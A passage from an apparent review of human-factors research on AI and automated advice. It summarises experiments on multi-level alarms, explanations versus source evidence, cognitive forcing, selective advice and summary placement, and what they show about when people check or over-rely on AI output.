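The extra levels significantly reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. The estimates suggest a small drop in misses, which an experiment with about 15 people per group could easily fail to detect. Performance on the ordering task did not differ.

Students with four levels made the fewest wrong decisions overall, but they treated yellow almost exactly like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students had mentally reduced the four levels to two, with the dividing line between yellow and amber. If so, the benefit may have come from the stricter dividing line rather than from the extra detail.

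*Do we really need more stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested that explanation by adding a two-level alarm with that stricter threshold. About 69% of its alarms were true, compared with 43% for the ordinary two-level alarm. The stricter alarm itself missed more faults, because it stayed green in cases where a graded alarm would have turned yellow. Yet people using it missed the fewest faults of any group and were best at telling faulty containers from good ones.

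This is because everyone in this group followed the alarm every time, so they missed only the faults that didn't trigger it, around seven of the 30. People with the more sensitive two-level alarm received warnings about nearly all the faults but ignored so many warnings that they missed more faults. Of the 14 people with the four-level alarm, 10 ignored nearly all the weakest warnings, and half responded to nearly all the stronger ones, as they did to red alarms. The four-level group outperformed the group with the sensitive two-level alarm, but the three-level group did not do so significantly.

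The stricter alarm is a good choice only if people can't check. The 34 yellow alerts in the four-level system contain about six real faults. If nobody can tell which six, repairing all 34 containers means about 28 unnecessary repairs, so it is sensible to ignore the alerts. But if a quick check always shows whether a fault is real, 34 checks will find all six, and hiding the alerts would remove people's reason to check.

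Adding alarm levels beyond four seems to make little difference. *The more the better* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) tested alarms with three, four and five levels on 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant.

An intermediate level can also reduce checking where it is needed. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), 60 students ran a simulated plant and watched for two kinds of fault. They could ignore or acknowledge each alarm, and acknowledging it opened the indicators needed to diagnose the fault. In the two-level version, half of the alarms were true. In the three-level version, "Alarm" was true 90% of the time and "Warning" 10% of the time.

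With the three-level alarm, students were much better at acknowledging true alarms and ignoring false ones. This is unsurprising, because the two-level alarm gave them no way to tell true alarms from false ones before they opened the indicators. Their diagnoses also improved. But they tended to ignore "Warning" alarms, so they looked at the indicators less often. This was a problem because the first fault could make the indicators for the second misleading. In one combination of alarms, students who had not confirmed the state of the first fault found it harder to respond correctly to alarms about the second.

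Extra alarm levels may help most when faults are rare. Clark and Bustamante gave 40 students a simulated flight in which either 10% or 90% of engine alarms were true. Likelihood alarms improved decisions about which alarms to investigate, especially in the 10% condition. When a two-level alarm is nearly always right, people can simply investigate every alarm.

### Experiments in which extra levels did not help

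Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to an alert that otherwise either warned of aircraft that would pass too close or stayed silent. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while monitoring a small traffic display. They could check alerts against the raw traffic data, which was always visible.

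In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the third level led to faster responses when the flying task was easy but slower ones when it was hard, although the feature was meant to help busy people. The design may partly explain this result. "Maybe" appeared only when an aircraft would pass almost exactly at the limit of safe distance, and about half of these cases were conflicts. They were the cases that most needed a careful look, but also the hardest to judge by eye.

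*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), an experiment on subway security, found that extra alarm levels could make performance worse. Graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, with up to nine seconds for each image. Three in ten bags contained a forbidden item. An automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used a two-level version ("Danger" and "Safe") and a four-level version that added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

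The number of levels made no significant difference with the 70% and 80% aids. With the 90% aid, students did significantly worse with four levels than with two. Their $d'$, a measure of how well they told dangerous bags from safe ones, was 1.87 with four levels and about 2.8 with two. The aid alone scored 2.56.

Participants could have done as well as the aid by treating "Danger" and "Warning" as dangerous and the other two messages as safe. They must therefore have overruled it too often, or at the wrong times. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, and recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable aids and two-level alarms for more reliable ones. Alternatively, less certain messages may encourage people to overrule advice that is still usually right, as low confidence scores did in the earlier experiments.

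Six people per group is far too few to support a design rule. The exclusions are also a concern. Twenty-one students took part, but the analysis includes only 18, and the paper explains only one of the three exclusions. That student was less accurate than the aid, which Zhou took as a sign that the student had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Yet the main finding is that a whole group did worse than the aid on average. The recommendation for less reliable aids has even less support, since four levels were not significantly better with those aids.

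The students also tried a form of selective automation, which hid the bags that the aid judged safe. Students with the 70% aid considered this unacceptable, because it would have hidden nine forbidden items in every 100 bags. Those with the 90% aid rated selective automation highest for trust, although most differences in ratings were not significant.

### How far this applies to AI advice

The plant experiments show that people will make dozens of checks that mostly find nothing, even when they have other work. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because a check took about eight seconds, followed the same few steps every time, and always gave the right answer. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer has to decide what to look up and which source to believe, and may still be wrong at the end, as the fact-checkers often were even with a search engine.

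The levels were also unusually informative. Red alerts were true 88% of the time and amber ones 29%, whereas a language model's confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones much less well. People had practised with feedback before they started, which few chatbot users do, and faults were far more common than errors are in a good AI's answers. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that people's tendency to re-check also depends on how risky the situation seems, and a chatbot's answer to an everyday question may not seem risky.

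The effort a check takes matters most. In the earlier example, the chatbot errs once in 100 answers, and the tool flags 108 of every 1,000 answers, nine of which are real errors. Suppose the tool marks ten of these flags red and the other 98 amber, and that six of the red flags and three of the amber ones are on real errors.

| | Errors found | Time at 8 seconds per check | Time at 3 minutes per check |
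|---|---|---|---|
| Check red flags | 6 | 1.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Check amber flags | 3 | 13 minutes | 4.9 hours |

A person could reasonably go through every flag if each check took eight seconds. At three minutes per check, most people would stop after the red flags and treat amber as green, as the students did with yellow. Whether they should stop there depends on how much harm the three remaining errors could do, and in a legal brief, catching them might be worth five hours of work.

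An organisation that needs someone to check the amber flags would have to set aside time for it and record whether it happens. In the plant, the software logged every check, but a chatbot user may check an answer in another program, in a book or by asking a colleague, so the organisation may not notice when people stop checking the amber flags.

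## Does showing evidence or reasons lead people to check?

A person may need three minutes to look up a doubtful answer but only ten seconds to compare it with the passage it came from. Easier checks might therefore keep people checking when a warning alone does not. However, much of what AI systems show beside an answer gives reasons to believe it, which can make the answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

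Suppose an AI judges that a used car's asking price is too high. It could show source evidence, such as recent sale prices of similar cars. It could give an argument, perhaps that the mileage is high for the car's age. It could explain its uncertainty by pointing out that no photograph shows the engine. Or it could give separate verdicts from separate inputs, for instance that the price seems fair based on the photographs but not based on the specifications. Only the sale prices let the buyer compare the AI's judgement with information that did not come from the AI.

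### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its example is an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But this doesn't help when the AI says there is no way through, because it has no route to draw.

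Many explanations instead mark the inputs that most influenced the AI, such as the words that led it to judge a hotel review fake. A reader who knows which words mattered still doesn't know whether the review is fake, even if the explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the model reached its verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence, while Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to judging a single answer. These views are compatible, since a faithful explanation may help a developer find a fault in the system without helping a user decide about one review.

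Fok and Weld list 29 earlier experiments and record whether people working with an AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when shown only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results.

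Their test fits the economic model of checking. In the earlier £1 example, nobody checked the AI that was right 90% of the time, because a check cost 20p and gained only 10p. If a quoted passage cuts the cost to 5p, checking becomes worthwhile. A persuasive argument leaves the cost at 20p but may convince the person that the AI is right 97% of the time, so a check seems to gain only 3p. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative.

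### Source passages and AI explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared evidence with explanations. They asked 162 Americans to judge details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

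The last two rows of the table are estimates, worked out from the reported acceptance and accuracy rates.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judged the answer correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
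| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People shown explanations were the fastest, but they caught only about half as many errors as people shown paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differly significantly, because the explanation group also accepted nearly all the right answers. If these rates held and the AI were right 90% of the time, the explanation group would be the most accurate, at about 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs. Explanations could therefore look best in an evaluation that measured only accuracy, even though people using them would miss six in ten errors.

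The explanations may have been unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and report whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped people find more of them.

The type of help did not significantly affect people's accuracy on single facts, such as a location. On longer answers, such as lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given an explanation. People given three paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers than people given the full article did, possibly because they rejected what the paragraphs could not confirm.

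In this experiment, people who had opened the information provided were much better at finding errors when it came from the article itself. The experiment doesn't show that explanations stop people from opening a source, because only one group had the full article and the analysis left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the information.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight obscure yes-or-no questions along with a fictitious chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Links increased acceptance of right answers by a smaller amount and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

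In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants clicked a link only 22–28% of the time. The minority who did click probably account for much of the drop in overreliance. The links may also have helped by looking credible, but that alone should have made the wrong answers more convincing too.

Explanations could also expose an error by contradicting themselves, which a reader can spot without any source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this, and people relied less on those answers. In an interview before the experiment, one participant saw ChatGPT state that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted twice.

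### Evidence one click away

Warren and colleagues tested whether people open evidence when it is on the same page as the advice. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and stated its certainty as a percentage. Its verdicts were right for half of the claims. Two boxes on the page opened the documents the AI had used. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

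Everyone had access to the same evidence, and only the explanation varied. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
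| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Both kinds of explanation led people to open less evidence, much as scores on reasoning steps reduced searching in the medical experiment. But there was no significant difference in how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

One reason may be that the explanations quoted the documents, so people who read an explanation had already seen some of the evidence. Opening fewer boxes therefore doesn't necessarily mean checking less. Several participants said they had noticed errors by comparing an explanation with its source, which participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues could not do. Access to the source may have limited the harm from explanations, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

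The explanations of uncertainty did no better than the others at preventing overreliance. Some participants understandably found them confusing. For example, the AI was 31% certain that the windmill claim was false, and its explanation cited part of a headline as a reason for more certainty and another part of the same headline as a reason for less. A clearer account of what was missing or disputed might have prompted more checking.

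Almost everyone opened at least some evidence, a far larger share than usually click on links. Convenience is a likely reason, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it mattered, because no group had to follow links. The task also encouraged scrutiny because it asked people to decide whether to use the AI's verdict. In an earlier version, which asked whether each claim was true, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

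### Explanations that cite the question

An explanation can also point to evidence the person already has. In the quiz tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered questions and then saw answers from two AI systems. Each AI answer came with a confidence score and an explanation. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

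The players could test such an explanation at once by rereading the question. One team had given the same answer as an AI that was 95% confident. The other AI was only 80% confident in a different answer, but a player trusted its citation more because it used the wording of the question, and the team switched to that answer, which was correct.

The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so systems that cited clues may have been better at the questions. Explanations also seem to account for few of the players' changed answers. A researcher who watched recordings of the games attributed 4.4% of the changes to explanations, 54.8% to agreement between the AIs and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge.

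Players also judged explanations partly by the wrong features. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a right answer, but players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations and how closely its wording resembled the question. Of the leading features, only whether an explanation rested on specific evidence predicted both correctness and players' choices. A quotation gives people something to check, but they may take it as a sign of quality and not read it closely.

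### Splitting advice into parts

Giving people a separate AI verdict for each input seems to offer them another way to check the advice, because a conflict between verdicts might reveal an error. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers.

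The researchers asked the model for one verdict from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also saw written explanations.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
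| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues count every right decision as appropriate reliance, and by that measure it rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations. But people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered correction of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these changes raised overall accuracy by about two points, a gain that was not quite statistically significant. If the AI had been right half the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

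Explanations had a similar effect. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Correction of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this drop could be due to chance. Everyone would have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts.

When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered correction of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

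People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed. The same model also produced all the verdicts, so it could make the same mistake twice. Agreement was probably more informative in the quiz tournaments, where different people had built the AI systems. Even there, when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer more than 10% of the time.

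The selection of listings also makes this a hard test of whether conflicting verdicts can warn people of errors. In ordinary use, conflict may well signal an error, and people who received feedback might learn to look more closely. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid falsely reassuring people when the verdicts agree. But their participants ignored conflict, so the display would probably also have to show how often such advice is wrong.

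The experiment did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts or then went back to the photographs. Mishra and colleagues connect their result to Fok and Weld's argument because the extra information described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. The bar graphs that reduced underreliance in the earlier vehicle task were easier to check because students could compare them with a map.

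### Explaining only confident answers

If explanations make all advice more persuasive, a system could show them only with the advice most likely to be right. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues propose explaining an answer only when the AI's confidence passes a threshold.

The proposal is based on an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, once before and once after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Half the students also saw the AI's reasons, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count.

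When the AI was right, students without explanations gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 87.4%, and students with explanations gave it 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 14.3% without explanations and 9.4% with them. The greatest harm was to students who had favoured the correct diagnosis before they saw wrong advice. Afterwards they gave that diagnosis a probability of only 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

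Because the AI was usually right, explanations still helped on average. The researchers put the gain at 3.2 points, and calculate that explaining only answers with more than 85% confidence would increase it to 3.8. They did not test this rule on anyone, and their own figures cast doubt on the estimate. They assume that 45% of answers pass the threshold and that 91% of those are right. The average effect of an explanation in their calculation is a gain of 6.0 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.4 when it is wrong. If these effects are the same at every level of confidence, the rule gains only

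$$0.45\times(0.91\times 6.0-0.09\times 4.4)\approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The rule does worse than explaining everything because the AI is still right about 58% of the time when its confidence is below the threshold, so explanations help on average there too. With these effects, explanations do more harm than good only when the AI is right less than about 42% of the time. The rule can therefore do better than explaining everything only if explanations help much more when the AI is confident, or if the threshold is much lower.

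The rule would also leave explanations on confident errors, which are the most dangerous. By the same figures, about four in every 100 cases would combine a wrong diagnosis, high confidence and a persuasive explanation. Users might also learn to treat a missing explanation as a coarse signal of low confidence, which could prompt them to investigate or simply to reject the advice.

### When information invites inspection

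The diagnostic explanations show that people can check the evidence an AI gives them and still be misled, if the AI has chosen only the facts that support its conclusion. A student could confirm from the case notes that the patient had abdominal pain and a high white cell count, but the diagnosis could still be wrong because the explanation left out a symptom that pointed to a different one.

Added information is therefore most likely to lead to useful checking when people can quickly compare it with something other than the AI's own account, and when that comparison nearly settles the question. A passage that gives the location of a study meets both conditions. A clue quoted from a quiz question is just as easy to compare, but may not settle the answer. Two verdicts from the same model give people nothing outside the model to compare, so they can do little except feel reassured or ignore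 the verdicts.

*VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study that included experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). Even these experts could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

For a question of judgement, such as a diagnosis or a summary of a long article, the system would have to show evidence against its answer as well as for it. Irons and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which showing a case for and against a claim reduced overreliance without eliminating it. But if one model writes both sides, it can omit the same fact from both. Passages taken directly from sources, including some retrieved because they support a different answer, would give people a better chance of finding what the AI missed. They would also take longer to read, so the advice would save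 less time.

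## Should advice be delayed, given in steps or held back?

Evidence beside an answer does little good if people accept the answer before reading the evidence. A designer could instead change the order in which information appears. In the biodiversity question, the page might hide the chatbot's answer, "Venezuela," until the person has tried to answer, read a source or asked for help. The table describes the main designs as sequences of screens.

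| Design | Sequence of screens | What it should preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | Question and advice, then decision | Speed |
| Forced wait | Question, pause, advice, decision | Time to think |
| Own judgement first | Question, first answer, advice, final answer | An independent view |
| Prediction, then explanation | Question, first answer, AI's answer, AI's reasons, with a chance to revise after each | Separate judgements of the answer and the reasons |
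| Evidence without a recommendation | Question and evidence, then decision | The person's own reasoning |
| Advice on request | Question, advice if the person asks, decision | Unaided work on cases the person can handle |
| Advice only on disagreement | Question, first answer, advice if it differs, final answer | An independent view, with fewer interruptions |
| Abstention | Question, advice or "no advice available", decision | Effort on cases the AI handles badly |

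Delaying advice, giving it in steps and holding it back all hide the AI's answer for some of the time. When the AI is usually right, this can lower accuracy and slow people down, so it is worthwhile only if it makes people better at spotting wrong advice, not just less willing to take advice.

### Cognitive forcing

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, steps at the moment of decision that move a person from quick, habitual thinking to slower analysis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is worth following. If so, a better explanation won't help, because people won't read it closely enough.

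In one study, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four substitutes, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Two groups saw all this immediately, one of them with a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. Three other groups saw the same suggestions later. One waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, one had to make a choice first, and one had to click a button. A sixth group had no AI.

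The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing everything at once, but people still followed wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. People overrelied least with the designs they found most difficult, liked least and trusted least. In ordinary use, they might well switch such a design off or choose a product without it.

People with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how motivated someone is to think hard, gained more from forcing than others did. Those who gained less are probably more inclined to accept advice without much thought.

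Forcing doesn't always work either. In an experiment with 373 people in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

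### Do people examine the advice or just resist it?

A fall in overreliance might mean that people examine the advice more closely, or only that they favour their own answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for closer examination by measuring what people learned, because someone who has thought about an explanation should be able to use it later without the AI.

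Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants met each fact three times: once without help, once with whatever help the experiment was testing, and once more without help. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement from the first question to a later one as a share of the improvement possible:

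$$c=\frac{\text{later accuracy}-\text{first accuracy}}{1-\text{first accuracy}}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. When accuracy fell, they divided by the first accuracy instead.

Three separate experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested a different design. Each compared the AI's help with two kinds of feedback given after the answer: a bare "Correct" or "Not quite", and the same words with an explanation. The table shows the average scores.

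| AI design | Improvement with AI's help | Improvement with bare feedback | Learning from AI | Learning from bare feedback | Learning from explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

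All three designs helped people answer the immediate question. But people who saw a recommendation, even after answering first, learned no more than people who got feedback alone. Gajos and Mamykina had expected answering first to lead to learning. They suggest it may reduce overreliance because people reflect more on what they already know and stick to it, not because they carefully combine it with the AI's information.

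People who saw only the explanation had to work out which meal it favoured, and they learned about as much as people who got explained feedback. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. The researchers took the idea from work on navigation aids, in which people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows, but learned more about the route.

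Learning is only an indirect sign of monitoring. The AI in these experiments was always right, so nobody could overrely on it. A fact such as "avocados are a significant source of fat" nearly answers a question about which meal is fattier. The person reasons from the fact but doesn't check it, so a false fact would presumably mislead them too. The layout may also have contributed, since on-screen arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other designs. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, with a learning score of 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the rest.

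*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a similar design with advice that was often wrong. Participants first answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Some then saw an "implicit answer" from GPT-4o. For the admission questions, it argued for one option without naming it. For the jars, it gave the steps of an estimate without the final calculation.

On both tasks, people who saw implicit answers were more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was no better. They also took significantly longer over the advice and tended to make less use of good advice, although on the law questions that drop could be due to chance. Some people may have avoided bad estimates without judging them, because they never finished the calculation. On the law questions, the only addition that improved appropriate reliance was a sentence reminding people to verify the information.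 It reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

### Committing to an answer

Asking people to answer first also gives them an answer to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* studied this process in stages with 27 master's students, who worked on up to 16 visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel in a pattern. Students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, and finally its explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the areas that had most affected the AI's output. They could revise their answer and confidence after each stage.

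Students' accuracy was about 50% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. The explanation therefore made students more confident without making their answers more accurate, so adding a stage doesn't necessarily add a check.

The researchers also examined 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident did so 35.9% of the time. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adoption by about 42%. This held after the researchers adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, so even among students who were wrong, the more confident ones were less likely to switch.

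That reluctance was sometimes justified, since the reported percentages imply that the AI was right in only about half of these disagreements. Still, confidence is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting advice unless it reflects accuracy, and these students solved little more than a third of the puzzles alone. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from having already committed to an answer and how much from initial confidence.

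### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate advice with later and more selective advice. Participants in Germany saw pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. A real face-recognition model had judged every pair and was right on 92.5% of them. Participants knew that the model could be wrong, but not how often. They received no feedback, and the best 10% earned a bonus.

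In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Someone who doesn't see the advice can't be misled or corrected by it. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with advice on request. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but the difference was not clear, probably because the AI made few errors.

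When people did ask for the verdict, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were undecided and so tended to accept it. Asking for advice is therefore not a form of monitoring. It may even indicate that people are less able to catch an error, because those who can't decide between two faces have little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict.

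This complicates the earlier finding that forcing reduces overreliance. Kokje and colleagues point out that Buçinca and colleagues reported results for advice on request together with those for other forcing designs, so the benefit may have come mostly from making people wait or answer first.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, and the optional extra was a similarity rating, given as a percentage. Anything above 60% counted as a match. When the rating was optional, people asked for it more often on pairs where the verdict was wrong (20%) than on pairs where it was right (12%).

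But asking for the rating did little to help people. Afterwards they agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They became less accurate when the verdict was right and at best slightly more accurate when it was wrong. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the verdict, and the rating did not resolve that doubt. The AI had derived its verdict from the same number, so the rating, unlike a third photograph of the man, gave people nothing new to compare.

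### Advice only on disagreement

In the third face-matching experiment, each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict visible from the start, and 40 with the verdict shown only if it contradicted their first answer. They knew that a contradiction didn't necessarily mean they were wrong. By the reported figures, the verdict appeared on about 15% of the pairs in the last condition, so people were interrupted far less than if they had been shown every verdict.

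People changed their answer 44% of the time when the AI contradicted them, and they were fairly good at judging when to do so. They gave up a wrong answer 59% of the time when the AI was right, but a right answer only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, people who saw a verdict only after disagreeing with it did follow correct advice less often than people who saw every verdict at once. But the comparison is uneven, because everyone in the first group had just chosen the opposite answer, while many in the second would have agreed with the advice anyway.

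A fairer comparison covers every pair, whether or not the verdict appeared. The following shares come from the reported breakdown of decisions.

| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 25.6% |
| Final answer, verdict shown at once | 94.0% | 28.3% |
| Final answer, verdict shown only on disagreement | 95.7% | 37.6% |

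By this count, the selective design increased agreement with both right and wrong verdicts. An explicit contradiction seems to have influenced people more than a verdict shown from the start. This did not reduce overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. People scored 93.2% with the selective design and about 92.3% when every verdict was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 92.5%. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain, because each person saw only three of them in each condition.

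The first row of the table also shows a gap in the design. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake on their own, so they saw no contradiction and had no prompt to look again. Because participants knew the rule, they could also take the lack of a message as confirmation. Selective advice can correct only the mistakes that the AI doesn't share, and some pairs of faces are presumably difficult for both people and the AI.

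People were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when their final answer was wrong. But when they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when their final answer was wrong. In a job such as passport control, an officer who accepts a correction but still doubts it might spend more time on the case, which could be useful or wasteful depending on how often the AI is right.

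### Placing a summary before or after its sources

On many websites, the page layout determines whether people see advice or evidence first. Google puts its AI summary above the search results, and Amazon puts one above customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the summary's position matters, using four products sold on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

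The 278 American participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read its description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then whichever they had not yet seen. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited each product's summary into a positive and a negative version covering the same features, so some people read that the camera was easy to use and others that it was difficult. The reviews were also either positive or negative, and sometimes conflicted with the summary.

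A summary shown before the reviews moved people's opinion of the product about 0.89 points toward the summary's view, compared with about 0.39 points when it was shown after them. Reviews had a similar effect in either position, and when the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first.

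People didn't fully notice the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it affected their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. A warning to trust summaries less might therefore have little effect on people who believe they already discount them.

The experiment measured opinions that had no right answer, so it can't show whether either order led to better judgements. It also required everyone to look at both sources. In ordinary use, people who see the summary first may never read the reviews that could correct it. In the browsing data described near the start, people clicked an ordinary search result about half as often on pages with an AI summary as on pages without one.

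Putting the summary last would let people form their first impression from the sources, but a summary is useful mainly because it saves people from reading them. Wang and colleagues suggest showing a few sources before the summary as a compromise, though the choice of those sources would then matter a great deal.

### Simple first, details later

Progressive disclosure is an older way to avoid showing too much at once. Designers of early word processors hid advanced controls from beginners to reduce their mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed doing the same with explanations of AI output, based on how people reacted to a system called the E-meter.

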